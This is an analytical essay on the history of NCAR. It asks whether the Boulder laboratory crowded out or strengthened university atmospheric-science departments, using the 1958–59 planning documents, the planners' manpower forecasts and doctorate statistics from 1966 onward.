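# Did the National Center for Atmospheric Research Strengthen or Crowd Out University Departments?

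## What NCAR is, and what crowding out would mean

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) is a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, that opened in 1960. Its scientists study weather, climate, the Sun and the chemistry of the air. Its main sponsor is the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that also pays for much university research. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a nonprofit with 129 member colleges and universities, manages it. NCAR has about 800 employees, according to Physics Today's *What the National Center for Atmospheric Research means to the atmospheric sciences* (2026). UCAR, including NCAR, has more than 1,390 staff and spends over $282 million a year, according to WittKieffer's *UCAR president leadership profile*. The Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would break up the center, but a federal judge blocked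 the plan in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks dismantling of Colorado's National Center for Atmospheric Research*.

A laboratory like NCAR hires people that a meteorology department would like to hire, and it is funded partly with money that could have gone to the department in grants. The professors who planned NCAR had formed the University Committee on Atmospheric Research (the University Committee). In their *Preliminary Plans for a National Institute for Atmospheric Research* (1959), later called the Blue Book, they asked, among other questions, whether an institute would "weaken the position of the universities by competing with them for funds and personnel". They decided to go ahead, and people have argued about the answer since.

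### Meteorology before the center

A few universities, including MIT and Chicago, set up meteorology departments in the 1930s. During the Second World War, the armed services filled these departments with officers sent to learn the subject, and also paid for research. The field lost ground after the war, and NCAR (now called NSF NCAR) describes meteorology in that period as a poor relation of the other sciences.

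People usually cite figures from a committee that the National Academy of Sciences appointed in 1956 to study the state of meteorology. Hallgren (1974) lists the committee's findings in a UCAR-commissioned history, *The University Corporation and The National Center for Atmospheric Research 1960-1970*. Ninety percent of working meteorologists were government employees, and most of those made forecasts. A smaller share of meteorologists held doctorates than in any other major science, and a larger share had no degree. According to UCAR's *Postwar pioneers* (2010), what research money there was came mostly from the military, went to applied work and was unreliable.

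Basic research was a tiny part of all this. The University Committee consulted about 150 research scientists in 1958 and estimated that they were perhaps half of those doing basic atmospheric research in the country, which implies a total of about 300. Physics Today gives an average of ten new doctorates a year between 1953 and 1957. Fourteen universities sat on the University Committee, thirteen of them because they had a meteorology department that offered the doctorate, so these departments averaged less than one PhD a year each. The universities lacked qualified candidates as well as money for students. Hallgren records that in 1958 they already had assistantships they could not fill.

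Lewis (2010), in a talk on the history of the University of Oklahoma's meteorology program, counts twelve new meteorology departments in the United States between the end of the war and the late 1950s. That doesn't quite fit the story of postwar decline that NCAR and UCAR like to tell, which makes their own arrival look better. Both are probably right, because departments were multiplying but most of them were very small.

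In January 1958 the Academy's committee recommended increasing support for basic research in meteorology by 50 to 100 percent and creating a national institute, which a corporation of universities would run under contract to NSF. Within weeks, heads of meteorology departments had formed the University Committee, chaired by Henry Houghton of MIT. They finished the Blue Book in February 1959 and incorporated UCAR the following month. In 1960 NSF signed the contract that started NCAR.

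### Crowding out, crowding in and the missing comparison

A field's academic base is its university departments, with their faculty, students, new doctorates and research money. A research center crowds out that base if the base ends up smaller or weaker than it would have been without the center, and crowds it in if the base ends up larger or stronger. Judging NCAR by these definitions means comparing what happened to the departments with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if NSF had never built NCAR. The counterfactual can only be estimated.

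A little notation makes the problem plain. Let A(t) be the size of the academic base in year t, and let A₀(t) be the size it would have had in that year without the center. The center's effect is A(t) − A₀(t). Statistics show something else, the growth since 1960, which splits into two parts:

A(t) − A(1960) = [A₀(t) − A(1960)] + [A(t) − A₀(t)]

The first bracket on the right is the growth that would have happened anyway. If it is large enough, departments can grow for decades even while the center holds them back. Likewise, a bad decade for departments would not prove that the center had harmed them.

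The first bracket was probably large. *Weather by the Numbers* (2008), Kristine Harper's history of computer forecasting, which UCAR quotes at length, credits the new forecasting method with giving meteorology a robust theory, a strong academic presence and a rapid increase in research funds. The first computer forecasts date from 1950, ten years before NCAR. The first weather satellite went up in April 1960, also without NCAR's involvement.

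NSF's grants to universities are harder to interpret. According to Physics Today, the number of universities with NSF grants for meteorology or atmospheric science rose sixfold between 1958 and 1962, and the money rose by more than 150 percent between 1959 and 1963. This growth doesn't show that NCAR helped the universities, because the first series starts two years before the center opened, and NSF had announced in the summer of 1958 that it planned to expand its support of university research. The Academy's committee had asked for the grants and the center in the same report, so both would have grown even if neither affected the other. The campaign for a national institute, which reached Congress and the state governors, may also have increased funding for universities. That would be crowding in, but the simultaneous growth is not evidence of it.

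### People, money and problems

A center can help or hurt departments in at least three ways. It hires people, takes money, and takes up research problems, along with the prestige of solving them. The table lists what one would expect to see for each.

| Channel | Under crowding out | Under crowding in |
|---|---|---|
| People | Professors leave for the center and their posts stay empty; new doctorates go there instead of to faculties; student numbers drop for want of supervisors | Physicists and chemists enter the field through the center; its staff later take faculty posts; students enroll because research careers now exist |
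| Money | University grants stall when the center's budget jumps; other agencies cut their grants because the center exists | The center's case wins new money for grants too; departments use aircraft and computers that they do not pay for |
| Problems and prestige | Departments abandon the questions that the center works on; the ablest students and the best-known results go to the center | University scientists lead work that they could not have attempted with their own equipment |

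In judging whether NCAR's hiring crowded out university departments, where the recruits came from matters more than how many there were. Nine in ten meteorologists worked for the government, so NCAR could hire many from the Weather Bureau without directly taking staff from any university. A professor who moves to Boulder is a loss to one department, but the loss to universities as a whole depends on who fills the position. If it goes to a new PhD who would otherwise have gone into government forecasting, universities lose some experience but have as many professors as before.

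The answer may also change with time. Research scientists take years to train, so in the early 1960s the pool of about 300 was nearly fixed, and universities could not easily replace a scientist the center hired. Ten years later, the pool could have grown because jobs were available. The University Committee claimed that some physical science students had already switched to meteorology because the planned institute appealed to them, but it did not say how many.

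Whether NCAR takes money from university departments depends mainly on whether total funding is fixed. If Congress has settled on a sum for atmospheric science, each dollar for NCAR is a dollar less for professors. Houghton took this seriously enough to write to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce in July 1958, urging them not to concentrate all their research funds in the institute. According to Hallgren, they assured him that their departments intended, in principle, to keep supporting all types of research institution, which was not a firm commitment.

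NCAR also competes with universities for money outside NSF's budget for the center. In September 2018 NSF counted 700 full-time equivalent posts at NCAR, and its main award to UCAR covered only 317 of them. Kevin Trenberth, a climate scientist at NCAR, told Physics Today that once his work outgrew what the center could fund, he had to write proposals to NASA, the Department of Energy and the federal weather and ocean agency, NOAA. Professors apply to those agencies too. However, a rise in the center's budget need not come out of university grants. The latest five-year agreement between NSF and UCAR raised the ceiling from $630 million to about $938 million, according to Meteorological Technology International's *UCAR renews agreement to continue managing NCAR*, but that ceiling includes transfers from other agencies. Grant totals also leave out what the center gives away, such as software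 that saves a university group from having to employ its own software engineer.

Problems and prestige are the hardest to measure, and the history of climate modeling shows why. In the 1960s NCAR, UCLA and a Weather Bureau laboratory were the leading American centers for computer models of the global atmosphere. Physics Today calls this arrangement ideal for NSF, which could concentrate its money in a few places instead of funding half a dozen or more university laboratories. For the departments, it meant that those modeling groups never existed. But NCAR later gave away the code and manuals of its Community Climate Model, so professors who had never built a model could test their ideas on it. A department that runs someone else's model may be weaker than one that builds its own, but the comparison only matters for departments that would have built one, at a time when modelers were buying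 new computers and rewriting their code every three to five years.

The planners hoped to limit this kind of overlap by giving the institute problems too big for a single department, but they did not apply this rule very strictly. The University Committee consulted specialists in hydrodynamic models, who said their work did not need very large facilities but still wanted it in the institute's program.

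### Losing share while growing

People who argue about NCAR often conflate the universities' share of a field with their absolute size. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a field starts with $10 million a year for research and, ten years later, has a new center and $40 million a year. The last two columns give two guesses at what would have happened over those ten years without the center.

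| $ million a year | At the start | Ten years on, with the center | Without it, same total | Without it, smaller total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 8 | 20 | 32 | 14 |
| Government laboratories | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Center | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 40 | 22 |
| University share | 80% | 50% | 80% | 64% |

The universities' share drops from 80 to 50 percent while their money grows two and a half times. A professor who complains about the share and a center director who points to the growth are both quoting correct figures, but neither figure shows whether the center did harm. That depends on what the universities would have received without it. If Congress would have spent the $40 million regardless, with the center's part going to grants, the center cost the universities $12 million a year. If the case for the center also helped bring in grant money, and the universities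 would have had only $14 million without it, the center left them $6 million better off, even though their share would have been higher without it, as the last column shows.

### What came along with the center

Running an institute, which became NCAR, was one of five purposes that the universities gave their new corporation in the agreement they signed in 1958. The others included fostering support for research at the universities and developing people for the field, and work on those began before there was a laboratory. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation agreed to pay for ten graduate fellowships of $4,000 each for the academic year 1959–60, a large number for a field that had been producing about ten doctorates a year. The American Meteorological Society ran a program of visiting lecturers with NSF money, and by January 1959, Hallgren writes, fifty colleges had asked for one. The University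 of Chicago held a summer workshop for thirty students in 1958.

The fellowships, the lecturers and NSF's grants did not depend on a laboratory in Boulder, so if doctorates rose in the 1960s, some of the credit may belong to them rather than to NCAR. The fair comparison for the center is therefore a 1960s with the university consortium, the fellowships and the larger grants, but without the laboratory.

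It is less clear whether that decade was ever a real possibility. Houghton told the universities in July 1958 that they needed a legal corporation to handle contracts with NSF, and the main proposal to NSF was going to be the institute. Without the institute, the University Committee might never have incorporated. The fellowships look easier to separate from the institute. The Academy's report had recommended a joint university committee on fellowships, curricula and student recruitment as well as an institute, each as a separate recommendation, and a private foundation paid for the first ten fellowships.

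## What the planners predicted

NCAR's planners put numbers and dates in their papers, which can therefore be read as forecasts and checked. The three most important are the Academy committee's report of January 1958, the University Committee's First Progress Report of June 1958, and the Blue Book of February 1959.

These documents were also meant to persuade NSF to spend about $71 million over six years, and a frank estimate of the damage to university departments would not have helped the University Committee's case. But most of the committee's members ran those departments and would have been the first to lose staff. The minutes and letters that Hallgren's history draws on are often blunter than the reports.

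### The money they asked for

The Academy's committee recommended more money for university research, a national institute and a joint committee of departments. It also recommended a tenfold increase in the American Meteorological Society's efforts to interest students, help with training at the Weather Bureau, and better advice to students about fellowships.

The Academy committee listed university research first, and the University Committee on Atmospheric Research cited that ranking when it explained why the institute would not displace the departments. But the Academy committee proposed much more money for the institute. It estimated that universities were getting less than $3 million a year for meteorological research, so its proposed increase of 50 to 100 percent was worth at most $3 million a year. For the institute, it wanted $50 million of capital over five years and an annual budget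 that would reach about $15 million.

The University Committee then made its own estimate. It surveyed seventeen universities, which together received about $3.5 million a year. They said they needed another $1.4 million immediately and $2.5 million more within three to five years, bringing the total to $7.4 million. The institute, according to the Blue Book, would cost $14.3 million in fiscal 1965. If the universities and the institute had received what they asked for, university research money would have doubled, and the universities would have had about a third of the combined total. The plan therefore included a falling university share, and the universities had agreed to it.

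### The objections

In late January 1958, about twenty department heads, officials and other scientists met in New York to discuss the Academy committee's report. Hallgren writes that they approved of an institute even though it might at first draw staff away from the universities. The only opposition came in a statement by Columbus Iselin of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, who thought it unwise to push ahead at that time. Hallgren gives no reasons for Iselin's view, which may have had more to do with timing or oceanography's needs than with meteorology departments.

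The clearest warning that the institute would draw staff away from universities came from inside the University Committee. An early draft of the First Progress Report projected a staff of 300 after five years. Houghton and Morris Neiburger of UCLA thought this was too high and would strip the universities of professional meteorologists. Horace Byers of Chicago cut the figure to 200. He also pointed out that many of these people would be engineers, electronics technicians and computer staff rather than meteorologists.

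The First Progress Report kept to the lower figure, with 100 scientists and 100 other professionals by 1965, plus support workers. Eight months later, the Blue Book had 108 scientists, 206 technical and professional staff and 236 support workers. Excluding support workers, the total was 314, slightly more than the number Houghton and Neiburger had objected to, yet Houghton signed the covering letter. This wasn't necessarily inconsistent, because the number of scientists had barely changed and the two reports may have sorted the other staff differently. Most of the 206 were also people such as machinists, programmers and laboratory assistants, to whom Byers's reply applies fairly well.

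The universities seem to have worried more about money than about staff. In his July 1958 letter to the Defense and Commerce departments, Houghton wrote that the "most critical" risk was that enthusiasm for the institute would lead agencies to cut their existing university programs. He said the universities would hesitate to sponsor a national center at all if this fear had a real basis. About 90 percent of their federal money for atmospheric research came from the military, and the plan was for NSF to become the new institute's main sponsor. An agency looking for savings could easily have decided that atmospheric research was now NSF's responsibility.

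In his reply, Paul Foote of the Defense Department promised continued support for research that contributed to his department's work. Sinclair Weeks, the Secretary of Commerce, agreed that basic research at universities had to continue, but added that nobody had worked out the details.

Military support was already unreliable before NCAR existed. Federal spending limits had ended a substantial number of university contracts in the fall of 1957, and by June 1958 the University Committee was reporting that cloud physics, among other subjects, no longer had significant military support. A fall in military grants after 1960 would be consistent with Houghton's fear, but it could also be the continuation of a trend that began before NCAR.

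Some of the public statements were guarded too. When the universities announced their plan in October 1958, Chicago's chancellor, Lawrence Kimpton, said that the institute's goal should be "to augment rather than to supplant" the research in university laboratories. In the same press announcement, Penn State's president, Eric Walker, welcomed an effort "to supplant individual effort with cooperative effort", though the two men were probably not thinking of the same thing.

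The Blue Book refers readers to the First Progress Report for an answer on competition with the universities, but that report has no separate discussion of the question. It comes closest in a list of principles for running the institute, one of which is that the institute should organize its activities to support and strengthen the universities' programs. The same paragraph states that the participating universities "are prepared to make initial sacrifices" to establish the institute. The report doesn't say how large the sacrifices would be or when they would end.

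### The manpower calculation

On staff, at least, the Blue Book has an actual calculation, which is short enough to repeat in full.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Research scientists at the institute by fiscal 1965 | 108 |
| Half of these, trained in the atmospheric sciences | 54 |
| Half of those 54, on the permanent staff | 27 |
| New meteorology doctorates over six years, at ten a year | 60 |

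The University Committee gave the third figure as between 25 and 30. It concluded that even if the output of doctorates never rose, the universities would produce about twice as many as the institute needed for permanent posts. Physics, mathematics and chemistry, which were much larger fields, would together supply another 25 to 30 permanent scientists. UCAR's *The Blue Book that started it all* (2010) quotes the planners' remark that this mixture would put a "relatively light burden" on any one discipline.

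The planners argued that when an experienced scientist left for the institute, a new graduate would be available to take the empty post. They did not intend to fill the institute itself with new PhDs, which they said would be neither reasonable nor desirable.

The Academy committee's survey of departments gives this argument some support. It found that departments were short of students rather than teachers. They had about one teacher for every ten students, and many could have taken 50 to 100 percent more. The University Committee estimated that the universities could at least double their output of doctorates without significantly expanding their staff or facilities. If that was right, a department could lose a professor and still train as many people as before, provided it could find the students.

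The planners expected the institute's scientific staff to grow from 8 in fiscal 1960 to 25, 45, 65, 85 and then 108, or by about twenty a year. A quarter of these scientists were to be permanent staff with atmospheric training, so the institute would have hired about five of them a year. That was half the number of doctorates the country was producing in the subject, but the planners presented the same figures as showing that the country trained twice as many graduates as the institute needed.

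One can also compare the 27 with the number of scientists already at work. The First Progress Report gives the same total of about 300 that the Blue Book's covering letter implies, but it counts meteorologists and atmospheric physicists with doctorates, roughly half of them at universities. The same committee produced both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent counts would be. In the Academy committee's data, 8 percent of about 5,300 meteorologists held doctorates. That suggests a somewhat larger pool of about 420 people, though not all of them did research.

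Twenty-seven permanent hires would be 9 percent of a field of 300. If all of them came from universities, they would be 18 percent of the roughly 150 university scientists. Spread evenly over the seventeen universities that did most of the research, the loss would be one or two people from a group of about nine. A department would notice that, but "stripping" overstates it.

### What the calculation leaves out

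In the replacement argument, a new PhD counts as equal to the person who left. But the planners wanted about 50 of the 108 scientists to be mature researchers, and they conceded that the number of pre-eminent people in any field is small. If a department lost its only senior cloud physicist and hired a new PhD, its headcount and the Blue Book's totals would stay the same, but its program would be weaker for some years. It might also lose students who had come to work with the senior physicist.

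The calculation also leaves out the visitors. Half of the 54 atmospheric scientists were to be visitors at any one time, so another 27 people would have been away from their usual jobs. Together with the permanent staff, they equal 36 percent of the university scientists of 1958. That is an upper limit, because visitors could also come from government laboratories, private laboratories and abroad. Some would have been on sabbatical, and so away from teaching anyway. If all 150 university scientists had taken one year off in seven, about 21 would have been on leave each year even without the institute. The real loss to departments would have come from longer stays, and the planners expected some visitors to remain for several years.

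The biggest omission is demand from other employers for the same sixty graduates. The University Committee contradicted itself about whether there were enough graduates. In June 1958 it wrote that the existing rate of training was too low even to replace the people leaving a field of constant size. In February 1959 it treated the same rate, ten doctorates a year, as enough for the institute to hire 27 people and leave plenty for others.

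A rough check suggests that the June statement was close to the truth. If a research career lasts thirty years, a field of 300 scientists needs ten newcomers a year to stay the same size. All sixty graduates are then needed, and each one who fills a post opened up by the institute leaves another post empty. This probably overstates the problem for the early 1960s, because wartime training had made meteorology a young profession. Only about 3 percent of meteorologists were between 55 and 65, so few were likely to retire soon. But the age figures cover all meteorologists, most of whom were not researchers, and people leave research for reasons other than age.

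Hallgren reports that in March 1958 the universities told the University Committee they wanted about 100 to 125 more professional people in the longer run. Not all of them would have needed doctorates in meteorology, but the universities alone wanted about twice as many people as the expected supply of doctorates. Most of the profession worked for the government, and private forecasting was also expanding, from 6 firms in 1948 to 26 in 1957. The Academy's committee wanted more jobs in industry, hoping that better careers would attract more students.

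There would have been a shortage with or without an institute. The institute would have made it worse in the short run unless it brought new people into the field, and the University Committee estimated that training them would take three to five years after a bachelor's degree. If the recruiting campaign had worked immediately, and students who started in the fall of 1959 had doubled the output of doctorates from fiscal 1963 onward, the six-year total would have been 90 instead of 60. After the institute filled its permanent staff, 63 would have remained, well short of what the universities wanted for themselves. The First Progress Report set a target of 50 to 60 doctorates a year.

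Some of the errors go in the planners' favor. In the Blue Book's schematic list of scientific posts, only 20 of the 105 in the three research divisions have "meteorologist" in the title. The rest include 22 engineers, physicists, statisticians, chemists and a few senior posts with no specified training. If the institute had followed that list, it would have hired fewer meteorologists than the calculation assumed. The planners also expected to recruit abroad, and some foreign scientists had already expressed an interest. The 27 is therefore better treated as a guess that could be too high or too low than as a minimum.

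### The safeguards

The planners offered the departments several protections besides the letters to other agencies, some much stronger than others. The rule about visiting staff weakened as the plans advanced. In June 1958 the University Committee's principle was that "the major portion" of the scientists should be transient or only quasi-permanent. By February 1959 the proportion had become about half. In March 1960 Houghton, Byers and a third trustee met Walter Orr Roberts, head of the High Altitude Observatory in Boulder and soon to become the institute's first director. Hallgren writes that they agreed on a strong central laboratory with its own research programs and a permanent staff, rather than merely a convenience for the universities. They also agreed that university research deserved encouragement, but Hallgren mentions no number for visitors.

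The University Committee argued that leaving the largest problems to the institute would protect teaching. If a university tried to run a fleet of research aircraft or study the whole upper atmosphere, its department would become unbalanced, with one project taking up everyone's time. If the institute ran the aircraft, professors could use them and then return to their own departments. This is the planners' best argument that the institute would strengthen university departments, and it depends on outsiders getting real access. The planners promised equal access for qualified scientists from any organization and said graduate students could do thesis research at the institute.

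The Blue Book also strongly recommends that the institute not become a channel for federal money to university researchers. Otherwise a department might have had to ask for grants from a laboratory that was also trying to hire its staff. The rule would keep the two budgets separate, but it would not stop Congress or NSF from cutting one to fund the other.

Fellowships were the only safeguard aimed directly at the supply of people. The University Committee first hoped for special NSF fellowships in meteorology, but learned that NSF could not reserve fellowships for one field. In open competitions, meteorologists had won only 6 of about 900 NSF fellowships in six years. The Ford Foundation did not give fellowships, which left the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Its ten awards were meant partly to advertise the field. A generous stipend would attract many good physics and mathematics students, and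 the universities would then offer assistantships to qualified applicants who did not win an award.

The announcement went out in 2,500 copies in January 1959, and 59 people applied. In April the trustees heard that the selection committee had made four awards. Hallgren doesn't explain why the committee made four awards and not ten, or whether more followed. If even a third of the 59 applicants had taken up assistantships, the scheme would have helped the departments more than the fellowships themselves did.

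### Other designs

UCAR now says the 150 scientists whom the planners consulted agreed on an "overwhelming need" for a national institute. They did mostly agree, although there were no formal proceedings and the planning staff wrote up the consensus from notes. They agreed less about what sort of institute it should be. Most participants in the atmospheric chemistry conference thought it would work better inside a single university's academic community. That would have brought its staff closer to students but also favored one university over the others, and the University Committee wanted an institute independent of them all.

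The National Science Board, which governs NSF, posed a more serious challenge. In September 1959 it authorized a contract of up to $500,000 for a small scientific group. According to Hallgren, the group would plan and coordinate research and manage facilities, but the Board did not envisage a central research institute or even a concentration of facilities. It had reservations about a central facility because it would have preferred to put all efforts into expanding university research.

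Hallgren worked from the corporation's records, so her account of the Board's position comes from the people it disappointed. She reports the Board's conclusion but little of its reasoning. The position still matters for the counterfactual because it shows that the body controlling NSF's money, and not just a few professors, had an alternative in mind, with more university research and a small coordinating office. If the Board had held to it, some of the money that built NCAR might have gone to departments. It might also have gone to another science, because the case that had persuaded Congress and the governors included a national institute.

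UCAR's trustees decided that nothing basic had changed and that "aggressive action" would get them what they wanted. They sent NSF a new proposal in November 1959 with more about research and less about large facilities. To make the project more palatable to the Board and NSF, they also renamed it the University Center for Atmospheric Research, but the name didn't last. Four months later, the trustees agreed with Roberts on the strong central laboratory that the Board had not wanted.

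### Forecasts to check

The planners' hopes and fears together give a fairly specific set of predictions.

1. **Size.** By fiscal 1965 the institute would have 108 scientists in a staff of 550, and an annual budget of about $14.3 million.
2. **Sources of staff.** About half of the scientists would be visitors. The permanent half would divide about equally between people trained in the atmospheric sciences and people from physics, mathematics, chemistry and engineering. If nearly all of the permanent scientists came from meteorology departments, the main assumption of the manpower calculation was wrong.
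3. **Doctorates.** Output would rise above ten a year, and the universities could reach twenty without significant additions to staff. Expanding the field as planned would take at least 50 to 60 a year. A flat or falling number through the mid-1960s would count heavily against the planners.
4. **University research money.** It would go from $3.5 million a year to about $7.4 million within three to five years, which means between 1961 and 1963.
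5. **Other agencies.** Houghton feared that military and other sponsors would cut their university grants once the institute existed. Foote and Weeks indicated that they would not. The timing and stated reasons for any cuts matter here, given that some had already happened.
6. **Temporary losses.** The January 1958 meeting expected any drain of staff to be an initial one. If so, departures from departments should be concentrated in the first few years, with the posts filled again and some scientists moving back the other way by the end of the decade.
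7. **Leadership.** The universities would "continue to play the leading role" in atmospheric research. The University Committee gave no measure for this, so it is the easiest of its forecasts to defend whatever happened.

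## Doctorates, students and departments before and after 1960

The planners wanted American universities to award 50 to 60 doctorates a year in meteorology, up from about ten. The universities awarded 34 in 1966 and 55 in 1970, according to the National Science Foundation's *Atmospheric sciences degrees awarded, by degree level and sex of recipient*. From 1970 to 1975 they averaged 59 a year, so they reached the target about ten years after NCAR opened.

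This rules out the worst outcome, in which departments trained fewer scientists than before because NCAR had taken their professors. It doesn't show that NCAR helped, because nearly every field was awarding more doctorates in the 1960s.

### The count year by year

NSF's table starts with the academic year ending in 1966 and stops in 2006. In the table below, each row is a decade and each column is the last digit of the year.

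| Doctorates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | – | – | – | – | – | – | 34 | 40 | 47 | 48 |
| 1970s | 55 | 59 | 78 | 58 | 57 | 45 | 76 | 93 | 77 | 84 |
| 1980s | 90 | 75 | 65 | 97 | 81 | 80 | 78 | 87 | 103 | 87 |
| 1990s | 83 | 108 | 120 | 99 | 129 | 130 | 125 | 149 | 125 | 124 |
| 2000s | 143 | 116 | 117 | 139 | 126 | 145 | 147 | – | – | – |

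Between 1966 and 1979 the universities awarded 851 of these doctorates, nearly three times the number of scientists who had been doing basic atmospheric research in 1958. The average was 84 a year in both 1976–80 and 1981–90, then rose to 125 in the following ten years. NCAR existed throughout, so its presence alone can't explain why the number of doctorates grew in some decades and not in others.

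The *Roster of Institutions Awarding Degrees in Atmospheric Science and Meteorology* (2025), from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), gives an average of 153.8 doctorates a year for 2019–2023. This is close to NSF's figure for 2006, but that may not mean there was little growth, because the two sources count differently. NSF's figures come from the Survey of Earned Doctorates, a questionnaire on which new PhDs state their own field, as the National Academies' *Historical Trends* explains. AIP uses the numbers that universities report to the Department of Education under the code for atmospheric science and meteorology. A student who wrote a thesis on clouds in a geophysics department might therefore be an atmospheric scientist in NSF's count and a geophysicist in AIP's.

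The University of Chicago, one of the first universities with a meteorology department, reported no degrees under that code, so AIP's number is probably low compared with NSF's. Some newer work may also be missing from both counts. In another NSF table, *S&E doctoral degrees awarded, by field*, atmospheric doctorates rose by 11 percent between 1996 and 2003, while doctorates in the "other" category of the earth, atmospheric and ocean sciences rose by 66 percent, from 83 to 138. If some of those graduates were studying climate, the atmospheric count leaves them out.

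The definitions match better for bachelor's and master's degrees, because NSF also took those counts from the Department of Education. The next table gives averages over several years. For comparison, it includes figures for all American doctorates from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients from U.S. colleges and universities*.

| Average per year | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorates | All US doctorates | Atmospheric doctorates per 1,000 |
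|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–68 | 206 | 126 | 40 | 20,430 | 2.0 |
| 1969–71 | 236 | 142 | 54 | 29,036 | 1.9 |
| 1979–81 | 351 | 175 | 83 | 31,204 | 2.7 |
| 1989–91 | 350 | 192 | 93 | 35,973 | 2.6 |
| 2004–06 | 637 | 224 | 139 | 43,709 | 3.2 |
| 2019–23 | 728 | 244 | 154 | 55,640 | 2.8 |

In 1959, ten doctorates in atmospheric science would have been 1.1 per thousand American doctorates. The field is therefore a larger part of American graduate education than it was before NCAR, but most of the gain came either before 1966 or during the 1970s. The fall since 2006 may be due to the change in data source.

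### The gap from 1958 to 1965

NCAR opened and hired its first staff in the years that NSF's table leaves out. For those years the Survey of Earned Doctorates combines geoscience, atmospheric science and ocean science, with 190 doctorates in 1958, 232 in 1959, 375 in 1965 and 404 in 1966. The 1966 figure matches NSF's later tables, so the combined series has no visible break. It is of limited use here, though, because most of these doctorates were in subjects such as geology.

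Estimating growth in atmospheric science alone requires comparing the planners' figure of ten doctorates a year with NSF's later figure of 34. The increase is 240 percent in seven years, or about 19 percent a year, while all American doctorates were growing by about 10 percent a year. Steady growth at 19 percent would have produced about 115 doctorates over the six years to 1965, compared with the 60 in the planners' manpower calculation.

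The planners, however, were probably counting degrees from meteorology departments, while NSF's figure depends on what graduates called themselves. A physicist who had studied the upper atmosphere could therefore appear in NSF's count but not in the planners'. All American doctorates rose by a factor of 1.95 between 1959 and 1966, so atmospheric science grew faster than doctorates overall only if NSF's method would have found 17 or fewer in 1959. The planners could plausibly have missed seven that NSF would have counted.

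There is still some reason to think the growth was real. Ten doctorates would have been 4 percent of the combined group in 1959, and 34 were 8 percent in 1966. A change of definition could explain that doubling, but the definition was presumably stable after 1966, and the share kept rising, to 11 percent in 1970 and nearly 15 percent in 1979–81. Given that steady rise, the field's share had probably begun to grow before 1966.

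The starting point was also unusually low. The National Academies describe the late 1950s as a lean period for doctorates in general, because the war had interrupted or postponed many people's undergraduate education, and the gap reached the PhD level in about 1957. Physics doctorates, for example, had stayed at about 500 a year for almost a decade before they began to rise by roughly 7 percent a year (Harmon, *Physics PhD's…whence…whither…when?*, 1962). Some of meteorology's growth after 1959 would therefore have been a recovery shared with other sciences.

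### Compared with other fields

The comparison is easier from 1966 onward. The table's broad groups come from NSF's *Doctoral degrees awarded, by major field group*. The three right-hand columns use three-year averages.

| Doctorates | 1966 | 1970 | Change | 1969–71 | 1979–81 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric sciences | 34 | 55 | +62% | 54 | 83 | +54% |
| Earth, atmospheric and ocean sciences | 404 | 498 | +23% | 510 | 569 | +12% |
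| Physical sciences | 2,655 | 3,893 | +47% | 3,757 | 2,607 | −31% |
| Mathematics and computing | 769 | 1,225 | +59% | 1,178 | 967 | −18% |
| Engineering | 2,301 | 3,446 | +50% | 3,412 | 2,500 | −27% |
| Biology and agriculture | 2,711 | 4,165 | +54% | 4,179 | 4,716 | +13% |
| All fields | 17,949 | 29,498 | +64% | 29,036 | 31,204 | +7% |

In the late 1960s, atmospheric science did about as well as the average field, a little better than physics and chemistry, and much better than the rest of the earth sciences. Someone could therefore choose the earth sciences as the comparison to argue that NCAR had helped, or all fields to argue that it had made no difference.

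The numbers are also too small to settle the matter. If each year's count varies by chance around an underlying rate, following a Poisson distribution, a count of N has a standard deviation of about √N, which is about 6 for the 34 doctorates of 1966 and 7 for the 55 of 1970. The standard error of the log ratio of the two counts is √(1/34 + 1/55), or 0.22, which gives a 95 percent range for underlying growth of about 5 to 150 percent. Every growth rate for 1966–70 in the table falls within that range.

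In the 1970s, by contrast, the three-year total of atmospheric science doctorates rose from 162 in 1969–71 to 249 in 1979–81. The same calculation puts the underlying growth between 26 and 87 percent. Over the same period, all American doctorates grew by 7 percent, while those in the physical sciences and engineering fell by more than a quarter. According to the National Academies' study, an "academic depression" began in 1968, but atmospheric science seems to have largely escaped it.

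Two things weaken this result slightly. First, the number of doctorates varies more from year to year than the calculation assumes. It fell from 78 in 1972 to 45 in 1975 and was back at 76 a year later, a rise that chance alone would rarely produce. Second, the growth rate depends on the years compared. With five-year averages, from 1968–72 to 1978–82, it falls from 54 to 36 percent. That is still four times the 9 percent for all fields over the same period, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

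If atmospheric doctorates had grown only as fast as all doctorates, there would have been about 58 a year around 1980, 25 fewer than the actual number. If they had declined at the same rate as doctorates in the physical sciences, there would have been about 37. The gap of 25 to 46 doctorates a year estimates the combined effect of everything that set atmospheric science apart in the 1970s, and NCAR is only one possible cause.

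### How soon NCAR could affect the numbers

A doctorate takes years, so a center that attracts students doesn't change the number of doctorates until long after it opens. Physicists who earned their PhDs between 1920 and 1961 took an average of 7.4 years after their bachelor's degrees, according to AIP. NCAR's planners had assumed three to five years for meteorology, which may have been optimistic.

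If someone who received a doctorate in 1966 had taken as long as physicists did, they had finished college around 1958 or 1959, before NCAR existed. If they had taken as long as the planners expected, they had finished between 1961 and 1963. NCAR existed by then, but even on the planners' schedule it would have had only 25 scientists in fiscal 1961 and 65 in fiscal 1963. Most of the doctorates awarded by the mid-1960s therefore went to people who had chosen the subject before NCAR was fully operating, and many had probably chosen it before they had heard of NCAR.

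New departments faced the same delay. The State University of New York at Albany founded its department of earth and atmospheric sciences in 1963 and awarded its first master's degree in 1967 and its first doctorate in 1970, according to the University at Albany's *Department Of Earth And Atmospheric Sciences Founded And Admits First Students*. At that pace, a university that started a program in 1960 because of excitement over the national institute would have added little to the count before 1967.

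This makes the late 1960s a poor test of whether NCAR attracted students, and the 1970s a better one. Students who left college in 1963 would have finished their doctorates in about 1970 if they took as long as physicists did. The growth that stands out from other fields comes after that date, when one would expect to see the effect of NCAR on recruitment, but also of anything else that made the subject attractive in the 1960s.

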